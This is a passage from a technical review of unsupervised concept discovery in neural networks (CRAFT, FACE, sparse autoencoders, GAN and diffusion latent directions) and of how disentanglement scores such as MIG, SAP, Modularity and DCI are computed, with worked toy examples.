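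CRAFT collects the images the model assigned to a class, correctly or not. Restricting the search to correct answers would hide the biases a user most wants to find. In one case, ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of shovels.

A classifier's last layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, which makes it difficult to choose a layer. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues showed crops to 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, and asked whether each crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time.

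For the fourth step, CRAFT multiplies each code by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records how the class score Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the random numbers except Mᵢ. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. For the zebra in the meadow, suppose the score for "zebra" is three times the code for stripes plus the code for grass. Then stripes have an index of 0.9 and grass 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts the maximum score of 1, because increasing either one always raises the class score.

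ACE and CRAFT both build their concepts before considering what the classifier does with them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that this can produce concepts the classifier does not use. Rebuilding the third crop as (2, 0.5, 1.5), for example, leaves a squared error of only 0.5. But if the classifier multiplies the second entry by 20, its score is off by 10. FACE therefore adds a second term to the NMF objective:

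½‖X − ZD‖² + λ·KL(h(X) ‖ h(ZD)),

where h is the second part of the model and the KL divergence compares its predicted class probabilities before and after rebuilding.

Bhusal and colleagues demonstrated this problem with images of trains that a classifier had labelled correctly. When they passed CRAFT's rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, it classified only 40% of the images as trains, compared with 100% for FACE. On ImageNet, they also removed the most important concepts one by one and scored how steeply accuracy fell. FACE scored 0.89 and CRAFT 0.75, where a higher score means a steeper fall.

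FACE has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained with the same classifier that the deletion test uses. It also needs careful tuning, since Bhusal and colleagues used a λ of 10⁻⁵ for two of their datasets and 10⁵ for a third. They did not test whether people understand the resulting concepts, and one example suggests they might not. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. If FACE's explanation is correct, the classifier's concept is not one a user would guess from the class name.

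### Sparse autoencoders

NMF solves for the codes and directions by repeated optimisation over the whole dataset. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a small network to compute the codes, so it can process activations in batches, like any other network. For an activation x, the basic version computes

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·(x − b) + cⱼ) and x̂ = b′ + Σ zⱼdⱼ.

The vectors wⱼ read the codes from the activation, the directions dⱼ rebuild the activation from the codes, and b, b′ and cⱼ are learned offsets. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out, this version minimises

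‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The second term penalizes active codes, so most stay at zero. In the zebra example, with all offsets at zero, w = (0.5, 0, 0) measures the amount of stripes and w = (0, 1, 0) measures the amount of grass. These weights give the third crop the correct codes, 1 and 1.

The penalty also shrinks the codes, an effect that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes as systematic underestimation. For a single direction of length 1 with true strength s and code z, the loss (s − z)² + λz is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a code of 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 gets a code of 0.

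A TopK SAE removes the penalty. It computes the same scores, keeps the k largest, sets the others to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error, so nothing shrinks the codes it keeps. But a direction whose score is never among the k largest receives no training signal and stops being useful, so designers add a second loss that trains these "dead" directions to reconstruct what the others miss.

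TopK also fixes the number of concepts per input. With k = 1, the code for the zebra in the meadow can represent the stripes or the grass, but not both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two other designs. BatchTopK allows more codes for inputs that contain more structure. A Gated SAE determines whether a code is active separately from how large it is, so the penalty need not shrink its size. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the ReLU and TopK versions both approximately solve the same classical problem of finding sparse non-negative codes for a given dictionary. The ReLU version penalises the sum of the codes, while the TopK version limits how many are active.

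SAEs have largely replaced the older methods for large models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that SAEs reconstructed the activations of four large vision models more accurately than variants of NMF at the same sparsity. However, SAEs trained with different random seeds can find quite different dictionaries.

An SAE cannot isolate every concept, even with more directions than the latent space has dimensions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a ReLU code is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single code can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Suppose the activations for poodles lie in the middle of those for other dogs. No single code can isolate the poodles, but several codes can if they are all active at once only in a region around them. If some other dogs lie among the poodles, no combination of active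 codes can isolate them, however large the dictionary.

### How a direction gets its name

The search returns numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers usually look at the inputs with the highest codes for it, such as image crops for CRAFT or passages of text for a language model. A person or another language model then describes in their own words what those inputs have in common. An older method, Network Dissection, treats each direction as a detector, compares the image regions where it is active with regions that people have labelled, and picks the best match, so it can assign only labels from that existing set.

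Before naming a direction, researchers must use judgement to choose the dataset, the layer, the number of directions and how many examples to look at. The examples with the highest codes may also be unrepresentative. A direction whose top ten examples are all tigers may also respond, more weakly, to cars. Zhang and colleagues use tigers and cars to show that naming and searching can disagree. If every tiger activates a direction but cars do too, someone searching for "tiger" will find the direction, but someone naming it from all the inputs that activate it will find both tigers and cars.

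*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require naming the directions. A language model is given five passages, four of which activate a given direction, and has to find the one that doesn't. Repeating this for weak and strong activations shows whether the pattern holds beyond the strongest examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ACE with 30 people. Asked to find the odd one out among six images, participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what the concepts were. When they had to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

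*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers that learn their own concepts during training, partly by asking people to name those concepts. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, which involved finding an intruder among five images, choosing an image to complete a set of four, or naming a concept in one or two words, with "no pattern" allowed as an answer. With the paper's own model, participants were up to 25 percentage points more accurate on the intruder questions and up to 64 points more accurate on the completion questions than with the other model. The names they gave were also more alike. About half of the questions concerned each model, so each person judged only a few concepts of each kind.

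### Do the concepts help people predict a model?

Recognising a concept is easier than using it to predict a classifier's answers. Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people make such predictions. They followed a protocol from an earlier study, which had recruited 1,150 people online. Over three sessions, participants studied images shown with the classifier's answers and an explanation to work out the classifier's rules, then predicted its answers for new images without an explanation. A baseline group saw no explanations at all.

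In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but had learned a bias that participants could discover. In the second, it classified leaves by features that are hard for an untrained person to see. The third involved two species of fox and included cases where the classifier failed for complicated reasons. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three sessions. The heatmaps come from older methods that highlight the pixels most relevant to an answer.

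| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 94.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the huskies but was barely better than a heatmap on the leaves. On the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, and 52.2% is close to chance when there are only two possible answers.

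Concepts may help when a classifier relies on one visible cue that a person can name, and mislead when it doesn't. A tidy list of named parts may persuade people that they have found the classifier's rule. Three tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but the fox result is a good reason not to treat recognisable concepts as evidence that someone understands the model.

### Directions that edit an image

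Researchers can see what a direction in an image generator's latent space means by moving a vector along it and watching how the image changes. Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random vectors into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In this setting, a concept is a change to the image, and a good direction changes only one recognisable thing.

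*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds such directions with PCA. The generator StyleGAN converts its random vector into an intermediate vector w, which controls every layer. *GANSpace* samples many of these intermediate vectors, computes their principal components v₁, v₂ and so on, and edits an image by replacing w with w + xvⱼ, where x sets the size of the change. Another generator, BigGAN, has no intermediate vector, so *GANSpace* runs PCA on the activations of an early layer and uses linear regression to find the corresponding directions in the space of random vectors.

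Large changes in pose and viewpoint appeared only among the first 20 components, while later ones altered colours, backgrounds and details. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components of a cat picture and randomised the other 504, the cat kept its pose but its appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions instead had no distinctive effect.

Single components often changed several attributes at once. One component for faces combined head rotation with gender, but applying it only to StyleGAN's first three layers left a fairly pure rotation. A person had to find this pairing of component and layers using sliders and then name the result, so the method is unsupervised only until someone chooses which edits to keep.

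Even then, some attributes still changed together. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that the training photographs are responsible, since advertisements show sports cars on open roads. This is the same problem as the bananas and the colour yellow, and a better choice of axes may not solve it. However, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that replacing PCA with ICA gave better and less entangled edits.

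SeFa, which Yujun Shen and Bolei Zhou introduced in 2020, uses the generator's weights and needs no samples. If the first layer computes Az + b, moving z by α along a direction n changes the layer's output by αAn, regardless of z. SeFa chooses the unit directions that maximize ‖An‖², which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. It assumes that a concept is a direction that strongly changes the first layer's output. Like PCA, it has no unique answer when two factors produce equally strong responses.

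Andrey Voynov and Artem Babenko, also in 2020, trained the directions instead of computing them. Their method generates an image, moves its vector some distance along one of the candidate directions and generates a second image. Another network takes both images and guesses which direction was used and how far the vector moved. Training adjusts the directions and the guessing network together to improve the guesses. On this view, a concept is a change that can be told apart from the other changes.

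That discourages directions that duplicate each other, but it doesn't guarantee that each direction captures a single factor. In the circles example, "larger and darker" is as easy to distinguish from "larger and lighter" as size is from shade.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models have mostly replaced GANs for generating images from text, and they are harder to search. *SCALEX* (2025) attributes the difficulty to their repeated denoising steps and their several inputs, including a text prompt and random noise. Diffusion models have no single vector w to analyse, so researchers have had to choose where to search.

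Several methods for diffusion models adapt ideas used for GANs. Some apply PCA inside the denoising network or analyse its Jacobian. Others train directions to have distinguishable effects. NoiseCLR (2024) learns directions that are added during the denoising steps, using contrastive learning to make the effects of the same direction more similar and those of different directions less similar. SCALEX notes that people still have to inspect and name the directions these methods find.

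*DiffEx* (2025) applies the contrastive approach to microscope images of cells. It builds a latent space from an encoder's output and a classifier's prediction for each image, learns distinct directions in that space, and uses a diffusion model to show how a cell's image changes as it moves towards the opposite class. Unsupervised search makes sense here because the differences between the cells may be too subtle for anyone to list in advance.

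In more recent methods, a concept is one of the ways in which images generated from the same prompt can differ. A model given the same prompt with different random noise produces different images, and *SliderSpace* (2025) breaks this variation down into directions that a user can control with sliders and combine. *ELROND* (2026) traces the differences back to a single word. It computes how the word's vector would have to change to turn one image into another, and then applies PCA or an SAE to these gradients.

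These methods make the third step easier because a user can watch a face age instead of guessing what a set of crops has in common. They can't show how a classifier represents age, and the edits reproduce any associations the generator learned.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Dictionary methods all aim to reconstruct the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) drop that goal in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They observe that a concept needs two directions. The decoding direction is used to measure how much of the concept is present, and the encoding direction is what the network adds to the activation when the concept is present.

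In the zebra example, the network writes stripes as (2, 0, 1), but the direction for reading them is (0.5, 0, 0). Reading with (2, 0, 1) would give the meadow a positive score, because grass also contributes to the third entry. The reading direction, unlike the writing direction, has to be perpendicular to everything else in the activation.

Applying the decoding direction to each patch of an image shows where the concept appears, and moving an activation along the encoding direction shows how the prediction changes. Multiplying the two results gives a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction through that concept.

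Doumanoglou and colleagues find the decoding directions by a soft form of clustering, in which each patch should belong clearly to a few concepts. They then estimate the encoding direction from the covariance between the activations x and the decoded amount z:

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z).

This formula assumes that the concept is uncorrelated with everything else in the activation. Among the three crops, those with more grass have fewer stripes, so the formula returns (2, −1.5, −0.5) for stripes, a vector that wrongly subtracts some grass. Correlated concepts are also a problem for ICA.

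Another term in their objective uses the rest of the network to favour directions for which uncertainty about the concepts coincides with uncertainty in the network's prediction. Like FACE, the method builds the fourth step into the second, and so assumes that a concept is something that affects the network's prediction. It recovered the true pairs of directions in artificial data, and on real vision networks it often scored substantially better than PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability. Those measures rely on Network Dissection, so they favour concepts that somebody had already labelled.

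### Starting from words

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, reverse the order of the steps. Their concepts are phrases from the start, so nobody has to name them. A vision-language model looks at an unlabelled image and proposes several descriptions. A second model, CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared latent space, scores each description by how well it picks out its own image from a batch:

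R(c, x) = log [exp(t·v/τ) / Σ exp(t·v′/τ)],

where t is the vector of the description c, v is the vector of the image x, and τ sets how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. The sum runs over the vectors v′ of all the images in the batch, including x. Xiang and colleagues used batches of 1,300. A description that fits every image equally well, such as "a photograph", scores log(1/1300), or about −7.2. One that gives its own image half of the total weight scores −0.7.

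Direct preference optimisation then trains the first model on pairs of high- and low-scoring descriptions, making the high-scoring description more likely and the other less likely. After ten rounds on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals, Xiang and colleagues collected the resulting concepts into a fixed list and represented each image by its CLIP similarity to every concept. A simple classifier trained on these similarities beat four earlier concept-based methods on all eight test datasets, which included galaxies and medical scans. It was also 14.6 percentage points more accurate on average than a classifier built from the model's descriptions before this training. For 39 images, human judges preferred the new concepts to the old ones 96% of the time.

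The most useful result concerns photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured calibration patches appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. S²COPE found these patches as concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, and flagged the affected images with 95.5% precision. After Xiang and colleagues removed those images and retrained the classifier, its error rate on malignant lesions with patches fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is still dangerously high.

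S²COPE assumes that a concept is a phrase that, according to CLIP, distinguishes an image from others. Like the video labels that Barami and colleagues generated, its concepts are limited to what people commonly put into words, and CLIP must also be able to detect them. They describe the images, not the latent space of another model. A phrase can identify an image perfectly without corresponding to anything a particular classifier uses, whereas an SAE can find a direction that the classifier uses but nobody has a word for.

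## How disentanglement scores are computed

Researchers use about a dozen scores to measure how well an encoder's codes match the recorded factors, and the same encoder can do well on some and badly on others.

A small example shows how each score works. Suppose every picture shows a circle that is either grey or red and either small or large. Colour and size are independent, and each value occurs half the time, so each factor has an entropy of one bit. We code the two values of each factor as 0 and 1. The three encoders below all preserve all the information about both factors.

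| Encoder | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) separate | colour | size | |
| (b) copied | colour | colour | size |
| (c) packed | 2 × size + colour | constant | |

The packed encoder's first code can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it determines both the colour and the size. Its second code is empty.

### Scores that hold a factor fixed

The designers of the β-VAE proposed an early score that many later papers adopted, now usually called the BetaVAE score. It uses images that share the value of one factor, on the reasoning that a code for that factor should then stay still. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows:

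1. Choose a factor at random and a value for it.
2. Draw 64 pairs of images that all have this value, and let the other factors vary freely.
3. For each code, average the absolute difference between the two images of a pair. This gives one vector, with an entry per code.
4. Repeat this to collect 10,000 vectors, and train a linear classifier to tell from a vector which factor was fixed.
5. Report the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new vectors.

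For the separate encoder, fixing the colour gives a vector close to (0, 0.5), because two random sizes differ half the time. Fixing the size gives (0.5, 0). The classifier can always distinguish the two vectors, so the score is 1. The copied encoder also scores 1, with vectors near (0, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, pointed out that an encoder can score 100% when it separates all but one of the factors. Suppose an encoder has a single code, for colour, and ignores size. Fixing the colour gives a difference of 0, and fixing the size gives about 0.5. The classifier learns that a nonzero difference means size was fixed, and it is always right. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% this way on dSprites, with shape left out of the evaluation. It had three codes, for the two positions and the scale, and did not represent orientation.

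The packed encoder scores well because of the same weakness. When the colour is fixed, the two sizes in a pair differ half the time, which moves the first code by 2, so the average difference is about 1. When the size is fixed, the average is about 0.5. With 64 pairs per vector, a threshold between these averages identifies the fixed factor about 99% of the time. The classifier can tell the factors apart if they move the codes by different amounts, even if the factors share a code.

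Kim and Mnih also found that the score depended heavily on how long they trained the classifier. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, has no classifier to train in the usual sense:

1. Encode a large random set of images, record each code's variance, and discard codes that hardly vary.
2. Choose a factor and a value at random, and draw a batch of images that share it.
3. Divide each code's variance within the batch by its overall variance, so that codes on different scales are comparable.
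4. Record which code has the smallest result. This is one vote linking that code to the fixed factor.
5. After many votes, assign each code to the factor it received most votes for.
6. On new batches, predict the fixed factor from the code with the smallest variance, and report the accuracy.

If V_jk is the number of votes linking code j to factor k, the score is

(1/N) Σ 1[kₙ = argmax_k V_{jₙk}],

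where kₙ is the factor fixed in test batch n, jₙ is the code that varied least, and 1[…] is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

If an encoder has only a colour code, that code is chosen in every vote, whichever factor is fixed. The prediction is therefore always the same, and the score is 0.5, the same as guessing between two factors. The packed encoder also scores 0.5, because the first step removes its empty code. The separate encoder scores 1. The copied encoder also scores 1, because either copy may be chosen when the colour is fixed, and both then count as codes for colour.

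An encoder with codes for four of the five factors in dSprites would still get about 0.8, since it fails only on the batches that fix the missing factor. Guessing gives 1/K for K factors, and Carbonneau and colleagues suggest using this to rescale both scores so that guessing gives zero. This correction is smaller when there are more factors.

The settings also differ between papers. Locatello and colleagues use batches of 64 images, with 10,000 votes and 5,000 test batches. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200, with 800 votes and 800 test batches.

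A later variant reverses the procedure by fixing every factor except one and looking for the code that varies most. This needs far more data. Carbonneau and colleagues tried it with 20,000 examples of eight factors, each sorted into 10 bins. The seven fixed factors have ten million possible combinations of values, so almost no two examples match on all seven, and even a perfect encoder scored below 1.

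### The Interventional Robustness Score

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores need images in which one factor is fixed and the others vary independently. Kim and Mnih concede that such images may be impossible to obtain when a dataset lacks some combinations of factor values, and that their FactorVAE score does not suit factors that depend on each other.

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, designed the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) for factors that are correlated but do not cause each other. In their example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Selecting the red objects then also selects particular shapes, but painting an object red would leave its shape alone. To estimate the effect of painting from ordinary labelled data, they average over the shapes at their overall frequencies, and not at their frequencies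 among red objects:

p(x | do(red)) = Σ p(x | red, shape) p(shape),

where the sum runs over the shapes and "do" marks a change that somebody imposes.

For one code and the factor it is supposed to represent, the score takes four steps:

1. Fix that factor at some value and record the code's average.
2. Also fix the other factors, and record how far the average moves.
3. Take the largest such movement, then average over the values of the first factor.
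4. Divide by the largest movement that is possible when the first factor is not fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

In the separate and copied encoders, a code for colour does not move when the size changes, so the score is 1. In the packed encoder, the first code averages 0.5 among small circles, and fixing the colour as well moves it by 0.5, to either 0 or 1. The movement is the same among large circles. With neither size nor colour fixed, the code averages 1.5 and can move up to 1.5 from that average. It therefore scores 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67 as a code for size, but only 0.33 as a code for colour, because size moves it twice as far as colour does.

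An IRS of 0.67 looks respectable, even though the code carries a full bit about each factor. IRS measures how far a code moves, not how much information it carries, so it can give little weight to a second factor encoded in small movements. That may be the right measure for someone worried, as Suter and colleagues were, that a nuisance factor will throw off a later prediction.

IRS can also fall below 1 for a perfect encoder. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that continuous factors have to be sorted into bins first, and images in the same bin still differ a little in the factor that is supposedly fixed.

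### Estimating the factor–code table

MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI need a sample of labelled images but do not require fixing a factor. Locatello and colleagues point out that all of them work in two stages. The first estimates a factor–code table, with a row for each code and a column for each factor, and the second condenses the table into a single number. Much confusion about these scores comes from treating the two stages as one.

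One way to fill the table is with mutual information. The evaluator sorts each code's values into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each value of the factor. Each entry is then

I(c; z) = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the share of images with factor value i and code bin j, P(i) and P(j) are the shares for each alone, and the sum runs over all pairs of i and j. For the three encoders, the tables are:

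| Code | (a) colour | (a) size | (b) colour | (b) size | (c) colour | (c) size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | | | 0 | 1 | | |

This method can detect a relation of any shape. It treats 0, 1, 2 and 3 as four different symbols, so it doesn't matter that the colour alternates between grey and red as the packed code increases.

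Another way is to train a small model for each entry to predict one factor from one code. If the model is a linear regression, the entry is its R², the share of the factor's variance that it explains. The packed code has an R² of 0.8 for size and 0.2 for colour, although it determines both exactly. For categorical factors, the entry is a classifier's accuracy. A linear classifier can't recover colour from the packed code because it can make only one cut. A decision tree can make several cuts and recovers both factors.

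The third method, used by DCI, trains one model per factor on all the codes together and measures how much the model relies on each code. If the model is a lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero), the entry is the size of the code's weight. If the model is an ensemble of decision trees, the entry is the code's importance, which reflects how much the splits on that code improve the predictions.

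This method considers the codes jointly, so it can find relations that the others miss. For example, one code might be a coin flip, and another might copy or reverse it depending on the size. A table of mutual information would show only zeros for size, but a model that takes both codes as input can learn to predict size.

A joint model has its own weakness when codes are redundant. With the copied encoder, it can predict colour equally well from the first code, the second or a mixture of them, so the table depends on which solution training finds. Carbonneau and colleagues saw this when they stored each factor in two identical codes. DCI's compactness score was 0.7 with a random forest, whose trees tend to use different copies, and 1.0 with a lasso, which can put all its weight on one copy. With four copies, the score was 0.4 with the random forest and still 1.0 with the lasso.

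### MIG and SAP: the gap between the two best codes

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) comes from the designers of the β-TCVAE, who objected that BetaVAE and FactorVAE depend on too many settings. For each factor, it finds the code that carries the most information about it and the code that carries the second most:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(c₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(c₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ).

Here c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ are the best and second-best codes for factor zₖ, and H(zₖ) is the factor's entropy.

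The separate encoder scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. In the copied encoder, two codes each carry one bit about colour, so the gap for colour is 0. The gap for size is 1, so the average is 0.5. The packed encoder scores 1 because one code carries all the information about both factors and the other code is empty.

MIG therefore gives the packed encoder a higher score than the copied one, although a person would find the copied one much easier to use for inspecting or editing a picture. MIG compares entries within each column of the table but not within a row, so it measures compactness and cannot detect a code that serves two factors. It is also a strict measure, because two equally good codes bring a factor's gap to zero and further copies make it no worse. An angle stored as a sine and a cosine also gets a gap of zero, as Carbonneau and colleagues measured.

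*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* notes that dividing by the entropy favours unbalanced factors. If nine circles in ten are large, the entropy of size is 0.47 bits, and a gap of 0.2 bits becomes 0.43 after the division. With equal numbers of large and small circles, the entropy is 1 bit, so the same gap stays at 0.2.

The paper proposes two variants. RMIG keeps the gap but estimates the probabilities differently, so that it can handle continuous factors and uncertain labels. JEMMIG adds a charge for anything else that the best code carries:

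JEMMIG = H(c₍₁₎, z) − I(c₍₁₎; z) + I(c₍₂₎; z),

where H(c₍₁₎, z) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the code and the factor together. Lower is better. The first two terms add up to the uncertainty about the code once the factor is known, plus the uncertainty about the factor once the code is known. For colour in the separate encoder, JEMMIG is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the packed encoder, it is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the extra bit is the size.

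Carbonneau and colleagues turn JEMMIG into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum, H(z) + log₂ B, where B is the number of bins for the codes, and subtracting the result from 1. For the packed encoder, this gives 0.67 with four bins but 0.81 with twenty. The code has only four values in either case, so the increase comes only from the evaluator's choice of bins. Another variant, MIG-sup, takes the gap along each row of the table. It gives the copied encoder 1 and the packed one 0, whereas MIG scores the packed encoder higher, so MIG-sup's designers recommend reporting both.

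The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score, from the designers of the DIP-VAE, applies the same gap to a table of single-code predictions:

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (S₍₁₎ₖ − S₍₂₎ₖ),

where S₍₁₎ₖ and S₍₂₎ₖ are the two highest entries for factor k. With R² as the entry, the separate encoder scores 1. The copied encoder scores 0.5, for the same reason as with MIG. The packed encoder scores (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, because linear regression cannot fully extract either factor.

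With classification accuracy, even the separate encoder scores only 0.5. The right code predicts the colour every time, but guessing from the other code is right half the time, so the gap cannot exceed 0.5. The packed encoder also scores 0.5 with a decision tree, so the worst of the three encoders looks as good as the best. For a factor with 40 equally common values, guessing would be right only one time in 40, and the gap could reach 0.975. This makes SAP scores from datasets with different factors hard to compare without correcting for guessing.

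### Modularity: one factor per code

Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score reads the table of mutual information along its rows. If m_jk is the information that code j carries about factor k, and m_j* is the largest entry in that row, the code's score is

1 − Σ m_jk² / [m_j*² (K − 1)],

where the sum leaves out the largest entry. The final score is the plain average over codes. Every code in the separate and copied encoders carries information about only one factor, so both encoders score 1. Copies cost nothing, as they should if the aim is to measure modularity alone.

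The packed code scores 1 − 1/1 = 0. The score of the empty code beside it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. An empty code then scores 1, so the packed encoder gets 0.5. With nine empty codes beside the packed one, it would get 0.9. If the evaluator drops the empty codes or gives them zero, the encoder scores 0 whether it has one empty code or nine. An encoder with ten codes often leaves several unused, so the way empty codes are scored can matter more than the difference between two methods.

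Codes of pure noise cause a similar problem, because the formula compares each code only with its own best factor. In a finite sample, such a code might appear to carry 0.004 bits about colour and 0.001 about size, and it would then score 1 − (0.001/0.004)² = 0.94. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) leaves Modularity out of its main ranking of methods because Modularity has a high chance level.

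Ridgeway and Mozer measure explicitness separately. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on all the codes to distinguish that value from the rest. They score each classifier by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random image with that value above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The packed code ranks every large circle above every small one, so size gets 1. It ranks a red circle above a grey one in three of the four pairings, so colour gets 0.75. The average is 0.875, or 0.75 after rescaling so that guessing gives zero.

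### DCI: three scores from one set of models

Eastwood and Williams's DCI uses the table of importances and reports disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. Let R_jk be the importance of code j for predicting factor k, with d codes and K factors.

Disentanglement measures how evenly a code's importance is spread over the factors. Dividing each entry by its row's total gives p_jk, the share of code j's importance that goes to factor k. The code's score is one minus the entropy of these shares:

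D_j = 1 + Σₖ p_jk log_K p_jk.

Taking logarithms to base K makes the entropy 1 when the importance is spread equally over all K factors. The overall score is Σ ρ_j D_j, where ρ_j is code j's share of all the importance in the table. An empty code has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the score.

Completeness does the same for the columns. Let q_jk be code j's share of the total importance for factor k. Then

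C_k = 1 + Σ_j q_jk log_d q_jk,

and the overall score is the average over factors.

Informativeness is the error of the models that predict the factors. To make higher scores better, Carbonneau and colleagues scale each factor to run from 0 to 1, compute 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, and set negative results to zero. The mean squared difference between two random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so random predictions score zero. However, a model that ignores the codes and always predicts the average has an error of only 1/12, so it would score 0.5.

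For the separate encoder, all three scores are 1. For the copied encoder, each code still serves only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. If the two copies share the importance for colour equally, the completeness of colour is

1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37,

and that of size is 1, which gives an average of 0.68. If the model relies on only one copy, completeness is 1. The exact value therefore depends on the training of the model as well as on the encoder.

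For the packed encoder, a tree model assigns all the importance for both factors to the first code. That code's importance is split equally between the two factors, so disentanglement is 1 − log₂ 2 = 0. Completeness is 1, and informativeness is also 1 because the trees can predict both factors perfectly. With a linear model, the code would be twice as important for size as for colour, so its shares would be two thirds and one third, and disentanglement would be 0.08.

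DCI is the most informative of these scores because it separates failures that the others combine or miss. Its disentanglement score falls when a latent dimension mixes several factors, its completeness score falls when a factor is copied across several dimensions, and its informativeness score falls when the representation loses information about the factors. In published tables, though, "DCI" often refers only to the disentanglement score.

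The same flaw also scores higher in a dataset with more factors. The packed code scores zero for disentanglement because colour and size are the only factors. Suppose the pictures varied in five more ways, each with its own code. The packed code would still mix colour and size completely, but its own D_j would rise to 1 − log₇ 2 = 0.64, and its Modularity to 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

### Exchanging the two stages

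Since the table and the condensing rule are separate, an evaluator can combine any table with any rule. Locatello and colleagues do this systematically, for example by filling the table with mutual information and condensing it with DCI's entropies.

In the copied encoder, the first and second codes each have one bit of mutual information with colour. MIG's rule reduces this column to 0, and DCI's completeness rule reduces it to 0.37. The scores differ because MIG's rule measures how much one code stands out, while DCI's measures how widely the factor is spread across codes.

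Changing the table can have an even larger effect. If a joint model uses only the first copy, the column for colour contains a 1 and two zeros. MIG's rule then gives 1 where it gave 0 before, although the encoder and the rule are the same. When two papers report different scores for similar encoders, it helps to check which stage differs before drawing conclusions about the encoders.

### DCI-ES and InfoMEC

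DCI's informativeness score depends on the model used to predict the factors. DCI-ES, a later extension, turns this dependence into a separate score. The E stands for explicitness and the S for the size of the representation.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses every part except size. To measure explicitness, the evaluator trains probes of increasing capacity, plots their error against capacity, and takes the area under the curve. Explicitness is high if small probes predict the factors well. A single cut recovers either factor in the separate encoder. In the packed encoder, size still needs only one cut but colour needs three, so informativeness can be perfect even when explicitness is not.

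Mueller and colleagues also relate perfect scores to the equivalence classes of identifiability theory:

- If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the codes match the factors up to an invertible linear map.
- If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, they match up to order and a separate transformation of each factor.
- If all four are 1, they match up to order and sign.

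The rotated circles are an example of the first class. These statements apply only to perfect scores, so an evaluator cannot use them to judge how close an encoder with scores of 0.9 is to any of the classes.

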